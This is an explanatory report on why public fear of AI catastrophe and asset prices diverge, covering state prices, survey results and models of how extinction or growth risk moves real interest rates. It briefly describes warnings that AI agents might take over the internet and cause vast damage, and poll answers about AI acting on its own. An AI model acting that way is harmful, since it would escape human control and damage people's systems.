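# AI risk in opinion and in market prices: why they diverge and what prices can tell us

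## How a belief becomes a price

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down because of the dangers of its technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and Altman called the risk of human extinction "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. On the next trading day the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell 0.48% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026).

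Economists often use prices to infer what investors expect, for instance about inflation. Some now try the same with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, assume that investors who take this possibility seriously will act on it. Long-term asset prices should then move, even for assets such as government bonds that have no direct link to AI. These movements are hard to interpret because a price depends on both how likely an outcome is and how much money would be worth if it happened. AI might make money either unusually valuable or worthless.

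### A price is not a probability

The simplest asset to think about is a claim that pays $1 if one particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Its price today is called the state price of that outcome. *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory* (Border, 2016) uses the older name, Arrow–Debreu price. Ordinary assets are bundles of such claims. A share, for example, pays a lot if the company thrives, less if it struggles and nothing if it fails.

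How much someone would pay for the claim depends partly on the odds and partly on how much they would value the money if the claim paid out. *Market-Based Probabilities* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a household that pays a lot to insure against a flood or job loss, even though it thinks either event very unlikely. The household would be short of money afterwards, so each dollar of the payout would be worth more to it than a dollar in a normal year.

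Suppose that a crash has a 10% chance, and that a dollar is worth three times as much in the crash as it is otherwise. Suppose also that the interest rate is zero, so that a certain dollar next year costs exactly $1 today. The claim on the crash and the claim on no crash must then cost $1 between them, since anyone who holds both is sure of a dollar. Each claim's share of that dollar is its probability times the value of money in that outcome:

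- crash: 0.1 × 3 = 0.3
- no crash: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- price of the crash claim: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, or 25 cents

Reading 25 cents as a 25% chance would overstate the danger two and a half times. A reader cannot correct the mistake from the price alone, because 25 cents also fits a 25% chance of a crash in which money keeps its ordinary value, or a 5% chance of one in which it is worth a little over six times as much. Nau and McCardle (1991) make the general point that observable market quantities are products of probabilities and marginal utilities (the value of one more dollar), and that a person's probabilities and utilities are inseparable.

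Feldman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis call the 25% in this example a market-based probability. They recommend such figures to policymakers because the figures reflect how badly households would need the money. They accept that the figures may be poor forecasts. They also say that few people trade the options that pay off in extreme outcomes, so the Bank has to extrapolate that part of the distribution, which is usually the part policymakers care about most.

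If money is worthless in the bad outcome, the product becomes 0.1 × 0 and the claim costs nothing, even if the chance of that outcome is 50%. Extinction is the obvious case, since nobody is left to collect. Andrews and Farboodi add that unlimited plenty for everyone would have the same effect, because another dollar would buy nothing people did not already have. An ordinary boom has a milder effect. If a boom has a 10% chance and a dollar is worth a third of its usual value in it, the claim on the boom costs about 3.6 cents.

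Economists combine all this in the stochastic discount factor, which is what a unit of consumption in each possible future is worth today, relative to a unit now. An asset's price is the average, over all possible futures, of its payoff times this factor. A safe bond pays the same amount in every future, so its price changes only when the factor does. A share price can also change because investors expect different profits, and one cannot tell from the price alone which happened. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds for this reason.

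### Yields, premiums and the person who sets the price

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. A US Treasury bond that makes a single payment of $100 in ten years yields 4% a year at a price of $67.56. If the price rises to $70, the yield falls by 37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), to about 3.63%. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions, so "yields fell" means bonds became more expensive.

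The real interest rate is the interest rate after expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% and expects prices to rise by 3% expects to gain about 2% in purchasing power. On the day of the share-price fall in September, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds climbed to 5.38%. Xinhua attributed the rise to worries about inflation, which can push up an ordinary yield without changing the real rate. Researchers therefore like to use TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Someone who buys TIPS at a yield of 2% and holds them to maturity earns 2% a year on top of whatever inflation turns out to be.

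A risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for an asset that does badly when they most need money. In the crash example, the claim on no crash costs 75 cents and pays 90 cents on average. Safe money earns nothing in that example, so the whole 20% return is a risk premium. The crash claim costs 25 cents and pays 10 cents on average, so its buyers expect to lose money, as people do on fire insurance. Risk premiums can also distort the odds of a rate cut that central-bank watchers infer from futures prices. D'Amico, who wrote a Chicago Fed Letter on the subject, told the news service MNI that people should not take raw quotes at face value because a risk premium probably contaminates them.

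A price reflects the beliefs of the marginal investor, the one whose willingness to buy or sell one more unit sets it. Imagine a thousand savers who fear a crash but never touch their pensions, and one large fund that does not share their fear and buys every share offered below $100. The share trades at $100, and the savers' fear has no effect on it. Feldman and colleagues argue that people who do trade keep trading until they all put the same relative value on one more unit of each asset, however much they differed at the start. They also suggest that people who stay out could trade if they saw much to gain, so their valuations are probably close to the traders' own. That seems a reasonable guess for inflation, but less so for AI catastrophe, where (as the next paragraphs show) the thing people fear may have no market.

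The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so no one can reliably profit from it. If everyone could see on Friday that a $100 share would be worth $110 on Monday, buyers would bid it up to about $110 that day. Even in a perfectly efficient market, though, a price need not match a probability. If all traders put the chance of human extinction at 50%, a contract that paid out only upon extinction would still cost nothing, because no one would be alive to collect.

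### Five different things called AI risk

"AI risk" can mean at least five things, and they would show up in different prices, if they showed up at all.

**Extinction** here means that AI kills everyone, after which no asset is worth anything to anyone. Suppose that, if people survive, a bond will pay $100 in ten years and a share will be worth $200 then, and ignore all other discounting. A 10% chance of extinction in the meantime cuts the bond's value to $90 and the share's to $180, so one share still buys two bonds. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the relative price of two assets that pay at the same date depends only on beliefs about the futures in which money still has value. A higher chance of extinction therefore cannot by itself explain a fall in AI shares against other shares. But it can change interest rates, which reflect the price of later money against money today.

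This helps explain why investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*), even though the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). The price they paid reflected what the shares would be worth in futures where people survive to own them.

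**A survivable disaster** cuts consumption sharply but leaves people alive to collect on their assets. For example, Amodei wrote in his essay that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As in the crash in the worked example, money would be scarce afterwards, so anything that still paid out would be especially valuable. Fear of such a disaster should raise the prices of safe government bonds (lowering their yields) and of options that pay when shares collapse, and it should lower most share prices. Extinction risk has the opposite effect on safe bonds, so the two fears together might leave bond prices unchanged.

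**Displacement** is a shift of income from workers and ordinary savers to the owners of AI, even while total output grows. Share prices are a poor guide to fear of displacement because the same news can be good for shareholders and very bad for everyone else. A translator who expects to lose her livelihood cannot buy a security that pays out when translators' wages collapse. Economists call markets incomplete when some risks cannot be insured or traded. She could buy AI shares as a rough hedge, which would push their price up, or save more in safe bonds, which would push yields down.

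**Losses to particular firms** are the easiest to see, since the firm's own shares and bonds should fall. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, who worries far less about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures like the flawed software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value. One firm's loss may also be another's gain. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes investors in September selling Nvidia, which depends on AI spending, and buying Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which could profit by cutting it. Because an index adds such moves together, it can barely change even when its members' share prices move a lot.

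**An investment bust** would follow if AI earned too little to pay for the data centres. Chipmakers' shares would fall, and so would corporate bonds, because AI companies have borrowed heavily. The CNA commentary *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) reported that AI companies issued about $466 billion of bonds in 2026 up to October, more than four times the previous year's pace. It warned that rating agencies assess each company separately and leave out the chance that many default together.

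A bust is nearly the opposite of the dangers Amodei described, since it becomes more likely if the technology disappoints, but both can lower the prices of the same shares. According to the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), investors worried for a long time that AI would not work as well as hoped, then early in 2026 that it worked so well that it would destroy software companies, and by September that AI shares were overvalued and the market too concentrated in them. When AI shares fell steeply in November, The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) linked the drop to three causes other than fear of catastrophe: circular financing (AI firms funding one another's purchases), a leadership crisis at Nvidia and Democratic gains in the midterm elections.

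### Three readings of a gap

If many people say that AI is dangerous and prices hardly move, opinion and prices may be measuring different things. A survey measures how likely people think an outcome is. A price also depends on how much money would be worth in that outcome to whoever trades at the margin. If so, the gap could remain even if everybody agreed on the odds, traded freely and made no mistakes. People can also fear AI and own AI shares at the same time. The investor Paul Kedrosky, in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, compared buying Anthropic's shares to catching "the last plane out of Saigon", because people are very nervous about AI and want to make some money before things get worse. This explanation fits extinction well. It is much weaker for a survivable disaster, in which money would be worth more than usual, so sincere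 fear should make protection expensive.

Another possibility is that one side is wrong. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay of October 2026, argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken. Investors may instead be the ones who are wrong. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) points to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the emotion it provokes. He writes that most of us would hold off on a cheap new form of nuclear power if it had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, yet similar odds for AI cause little alarm. This habit explains the public's lack of alarm better than investors', because a few well-funded traders without it could profit from everyone else's error, and their trades would move the price. The October essay also says that markets price rare disasters badly, but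 its evidence comes from cybersecurity and the insurance of cyberattacks, which are very different from the market for Treasury bonds.

The remaining possibility is that traders cannot act on what they believe. To profit from a disaster, a trader needs an asset that pays out if it happens, a counterparty who will still be solvent, and enough money to hold the position until then. Suppose a fund expects an AI disaster in 2030 and sells AI shares short in 2026, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the shares triple by 2028, the fund may be bankrupt two years before the disaster it expected. Even perfect timing would not help a trader who bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the profit.

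## What the public, experts and forecasters say about AI risk

In October 2025, 53% of American adults in a YouGov survey said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In another survey over the following months, the median member of the public forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.4% a year until 2030, about its recent pace. Both answers may be sincere, but an investor acting on the first would behave very differently from one acting on the second. Whether prices disagree with opinion therefore depends a good deal on whose opinion is measured and what they were asked.

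### The public

YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Amodei called for a slowdown. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added these together and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems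 could threaten human survival.

Each question is easier to agree with than the one before, so the rise from 53% to 63% to 73% does not show that fear grew steadily. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, and might tell Politico that the risk is moderate, but she would probably not have told YouGov that extinction was likely. An economist would need a probability and a date to compare her view with a price, and none of these answers includes either.

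Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what should be done about AI. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which very few thought AI should be stopped completely, since most also wanted the US to stay ahead of China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

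Americans also expect other harms from AI more often than extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Job displacement can coexist with high share prices.

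People also seem more worried for society than for themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026*, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. Since people mostly save and invest for their own lives, the 31% is probably the better guide to what they would do with their money.

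### AI researchers and company insiders

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking them for probabilities. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of today's AI systems existed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

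In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from the 2023 round. The question combines extinction with a loss of control that people might survive, so the answers don't show how much of the 10% is for extinction alone. The two outcomes could have very different effects on prices.

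Researchers also disagree widely. A quarter of them gave an estimate of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, from which Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field cannot agree on anything. A high estimate does not always go with a wish to slow down, since 34% of respondents would have been most optimistic about the next five years if AI progress were faster, the same share as for slower progress. When AI Impacts asked about particular dangers over the next 30 years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, but only 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can worry more about other things and still believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

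Some current and former employees of AI companies give higher figures, or similar figures over much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The last two estimates come from the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

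Nobody has shown that these employees are typical. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they include a disproportionate number of safety staff (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which the survey draws its list.

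In the one newer poll of researchers, the trade site Cybernews questioned only 103 of them, between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public side by side

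The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to several groups, which makes their answers easier to compare. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The figures below come from wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and wave 9 (19 May to 10 June), reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

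| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Median year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

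The public is the most pessimistic of the three groups about AI's overall effect but gives the lowest probability of a major AI disaster. Experts and superforecasters expect both serious accidents and large benefits. The public's estimate in the last row is also hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll. If most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity by 2050, their median estimate of the chance of an event that kills 50 people would have to be above 50%. The two samples differ, and some people may expect AI to destroy humanity later than that. But much of the discrepancy is probably because people who answer "somewhat likely" are expressing unease more than estimating a probability.

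Under LEAP's demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, experts see a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 75% chance that it will be by 2065.

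Wave 9 also asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depends heavily on the speed of AI progress up to 2030:

| AI progress to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so much of this probability may come from survivable disasters. Investors who shared the experts' view would have a reason to buy protection against those.

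Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and are scored on accuracy, without staking money. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which has to meet a harder standard, in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Some researchers who study bond yields use Metaculus forecasts to sort AI model releases.

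The AI Impacts respondents gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This milestone should be harder to reach than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work. Yet the AI Impacts date is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts', even though AI Impacts asked more than a year before LEAP did. Differences between the two groups, or in how the questions were asked, seem to matter more here than what the machines must be able to do.

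### Fast AI progress with ordinary growth

A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not show how the forecaster expects it to affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030, then forecast the US economy under each.

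In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

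The median forecasts of annual growth in US output, after inflation, were:

| Group | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in a rapid scenario where AI outperforms people at most things by 2030, the median economist expects the US economy to grow at a rate it last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. By contrast, Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' reasons for expecting less, which include slow adoption by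 businesses, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The economists are more concerned about how the gains are shared. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth.

Two people's growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how much capable AI would affect growth. Suppose Ana gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, and expects growth of 3.5% in it and 2.5% otherwise. Her overall expectation is 3%. Ben gives the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, but expects growth of 15% in it and 2.5% otherwise. His overall expectation is about 4.3%, which is higher than Ana's even though he thinks rapid AI progress is less likely.

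Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI, and less from different beliefs about the pace of progress. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), who argued that forecasters largely agree about the economic effects and disagree about whether the technology will arrive.

The finding matters for prices because interest rates depend partly on how fast people expect the economy to grow. Ana expects very capable AI soon but has little reason to expect unusual interest rates. If investors are like her, bond markets may be calm because investors think such AI would make the economy grow about one percentage point faster, not because they doubt the technology.

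The growth forecasts provide little information about extinction risk. Some economists mentioned existential risk in their written explanations, but a median forecast may barely reflect it. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and otherwise expects growth of about 2.5% would still give a median forecast close to 2.5%.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues report that reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to the main results, but they could not correct for differences in interest in AI, which nobody measured.

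### How much weight the answers can bear

The largest wording effect in these surveys is on forecast dates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2042. When it asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098. An employer seems to have little reason to wait another 56 years to automate a job once machines can do every part of it at lower cost, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys. A study that compared bond yields with "the experts' timeline" could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which question its author used.

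Probabilities have a similar problem because people like round numbers. The quartiles of the AI Impacts answers (1%, 10% and 25%) are all round. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose by only about two percentage points, possibly because few people answer 7% or 8%, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from one popular number to the next. Rounding matters even more near zero. A respondent who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it feels like the smallest sensible answer, even if 0.01% would be closer to what they believe. The two numbers look almost the same in a survey, but the first is a hundred times the second, and an insurer would charge far more to cover the larger risk.

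Respondents also face no penalty for a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes of $500, but the prizes were for good explanations, since the outcomes were years away. Prizes for accuracy could not work for extinction even in the long run. Respondents are therefore free to express loyalty, alarm or professional pride. They may still be sincere, but someone who answers "10%" may never have considered what they would do differently if they believed it.

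Who answers a survey can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean of the AI researchers in 2023. Slight changes to the question, the use of answer ranges and advances in AI since then may explain part of the gap, but the organisers also point out that the audience selected itself. Self-selection could also bias surveys with response rates of 10% or 3%, though the direction is unclear. People alarmed by AI may be keener to reply, but the review of forecasting methods warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

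Respondents may also be imagining different futures. A reader of Hanania's essay points out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to restrict AI, so their low estimates are no argument against restrictions. Williams's estimate of 70% is for a future without such restrictions. A market price should reflect both possibilities. If Williams thought a slowdown was nearly certain, his overall estimate might be low, and he could own shares without contradicting himself.

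Another complication is that LEAP often asks panelists what other panelists will conclude. This lets researchers eventually check the answers to a question like "will most panelists agree that AGI exists?". But someone who privately expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2045 if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it. After criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded part of a report that had presented these predictions about the panel as plain probabilities.

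None of this shows that traders know better. The risk of losing money gives a trader a reason to think carefully, but no knowledge of how AI systems behave. A researcher who has spent years trying to control these systems may judge the danger better, even if nobody pays her for accuracy, and superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate predictions. AI expertise helps less with the economic side of the problem, which an economist or a bond trader may understand better than the researcher.

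The experts' recent record is mixed even on technical questions. In April 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. If experts generally underestimate AI progress, AGI may arrive well before 2050, and market prices consistent with their forecasts would be wrong too.

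Traders can also read the surveys for free, and those who find the researchers convincing could trade on their estimates, at least for dangers short of extinction. But a trader who wanted to defer to the AI Impacts respondents would still have to choose between the quarter who say 1% or less and the quarter who say 25% or more.

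## What theory says AI risk should do to interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that real interest rates are the best outside evidence on when transformative AI will arrive. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years. If many people expect this, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate has to rise. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong.

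A loan illustrates the effect of extinction risk. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, and expects her usual income otherwise. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay or be repaid. Borrowing looks like a bargain to her at any interest rate below 100%. At 100%, she would owe $20, or $10 on average. If everybody shared her belief, everybody would want to borrow at any lower rate and nobody would want to lend. The rate would rise to about 100% even though total borrowing had not changed, since every borrower needs a lender.

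*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic paper that grew out of the post, defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. The 30% threshold comes from earlier work by the researcher Tom Davidson. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all work, the economy can grow about as fast as people add computing power and robots. Computer hardware has historically improved by 20 to 30% a year, which gives them a similar figure.

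### Deriving the interest rate

Imagine someone deciding whether to spend one more dollar this year or lend it at a real interest rate r. Lending costs her whatever that dollar would be worth to her today. In return she gets 1 + r dollars next year. How much she values those depends on:

- ρ, her impatience. At 1%, she values a benefit next year about 1% less than the same benefit now.
- δ, the yearly chance of extinction, after which the money is useless.
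- γ, her aversion to uneven consumption. Economists often assume that the value of one more dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. If γ is 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of a dollar to her. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
- μ and σ, the average and standard deviation of the growth in her consumption, which follows a bell curve (strictly, its logarithm does).

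She is indifferent between spending and lending when the cost equals the expected benefit:

1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here C₀ and C₁ are her consumption this year and next, and E is the average over the futures in which she survives. When growth follows a bell curve, this average equals e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 + r) is close to r and ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ when both are small, gives

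r ≈ ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Chow and colleagues fold δ into the impatience term and write 1/σ where this version has γ, but the equation is the same.

The extinction term is the simplest. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate, whatever the values of the other terms.

The growth term can be far larger. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, annual growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. But economists' estimates of γ usually run from about 0.5 to 5, so one extra percentage point of growth might raise the rate by anywhere from half a point to five points.

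Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because a fall in income hurts people more than an equal rise helps them, and they save to protect themselves. With γ at 2, a standard deviation of growth of 2 points lowers the rate by only 0.08 points, but one of 10 points lowers it by 2 points. Suppose AI news led people to expect one extra point of growth and also raised the standard deviation from 2 to 10 points. The higher expected growth would add 2 points to the rate and the extra uncertainty would subtract 1.92, so the rate would barely move.

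### How much a 20% chance moves a bond

Suppose that γ is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is normally 2%, so the real rate is 3%. Investors then come to believe there is a 20% chance that growth will immediately jump to 30% and stay there. The formula would now be badly wrong for a long bond, because a small chance of an enormous boom makes the distribution of growth very different from a bell curve. Expected growth is now 7.6%, so the formula would predict a real rate of 8.6%.

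In the boom, people would be about 2,600 times richer after 30 years, so a bond payment would be worth practically nothing to them. In the other 80% of futures, nothing would change. The bond therefore loses about a fifth of its value, and it could not lose more than that even in a bigger boom. With continuously compounded interest, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $40.66 at a yield of 3%. Losing a fifth of its value lowers the price to $32.53 and raises the yield to 3.74%.

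The same arithmetic applies if the 20% is a chance of extinction, or of extinction and explosive growth combined. If a bond matures in T years and has a probability P of becoming worthless before then, its yield rises by −ln(1 − P)/T. Over 30 years, a 20% chance adds 0.74 percentage points and a 50% chance adds about 2.3, only slightly more than 30-year US real yields rose during 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The effect of moderate beliefs about transformative AI is therefore easy to miss among the ordinary movements of long-term yields.

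If the same 20% chance falls within the next ten years, a ten-year bond also loses a fifth of its value, but it has only ten years over which to make up the loss. Its yield rises by about 2.2 points. The table shows how the timing of the danger (or the boom) changes the yields of bonds with different maturities, in percentage points:

| When the 20% chance falls | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
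|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Equal chance every year | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Years 21 to 30 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |

The 30-year yield is the same in every row, so it can't show on its own when investors expect transformative AI. That requires comparing maturities. Very short maturities don't help because central banks largely control them. A high real rate slows the economy over a year or two, but over ten years or more, the expectation of fast growth raises the rate. Chow and colleagues concentrate on long maturities for this reason.

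Uncertainty about long-run growth can also lower long-term yields more than short-term ones. An error of one percentage point in the long-run growth rate leads to an error of about 10% in consumption after ten years and about 30% after thirty. In Andrews and Farboodi's formula for this case, the uncertainty term grows in proportion to the length of the loan. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of one point in the growth rate, it lowers the ten-year yield by 0.2 points and the 30-year yield by 0.6. That would offset most of the 0.7 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI adds to the 30-year yield.

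Chow and colleagues built a fuller model to see what real rates would be if investors held particular AI timelines. In it, AI has some chance of becoming transformative each year. When it does, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. Without any prospect of transformative AI, the 30-year real rate in the model is 2.8%. These are the increases, in percentage points, under different timelines:

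| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The increases are larger than in the simple bond example partly because the yearly danger continues after the date in the left-hand column. In the last two rows, the increases are close to the yearly probabilities. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, and a 50% chance within ten is just under 7%. A real rate of 2% should greatly surprise somebody who holds beliefs like these, but it should hardly surprise somebody who sees a 10% chance by 2043.

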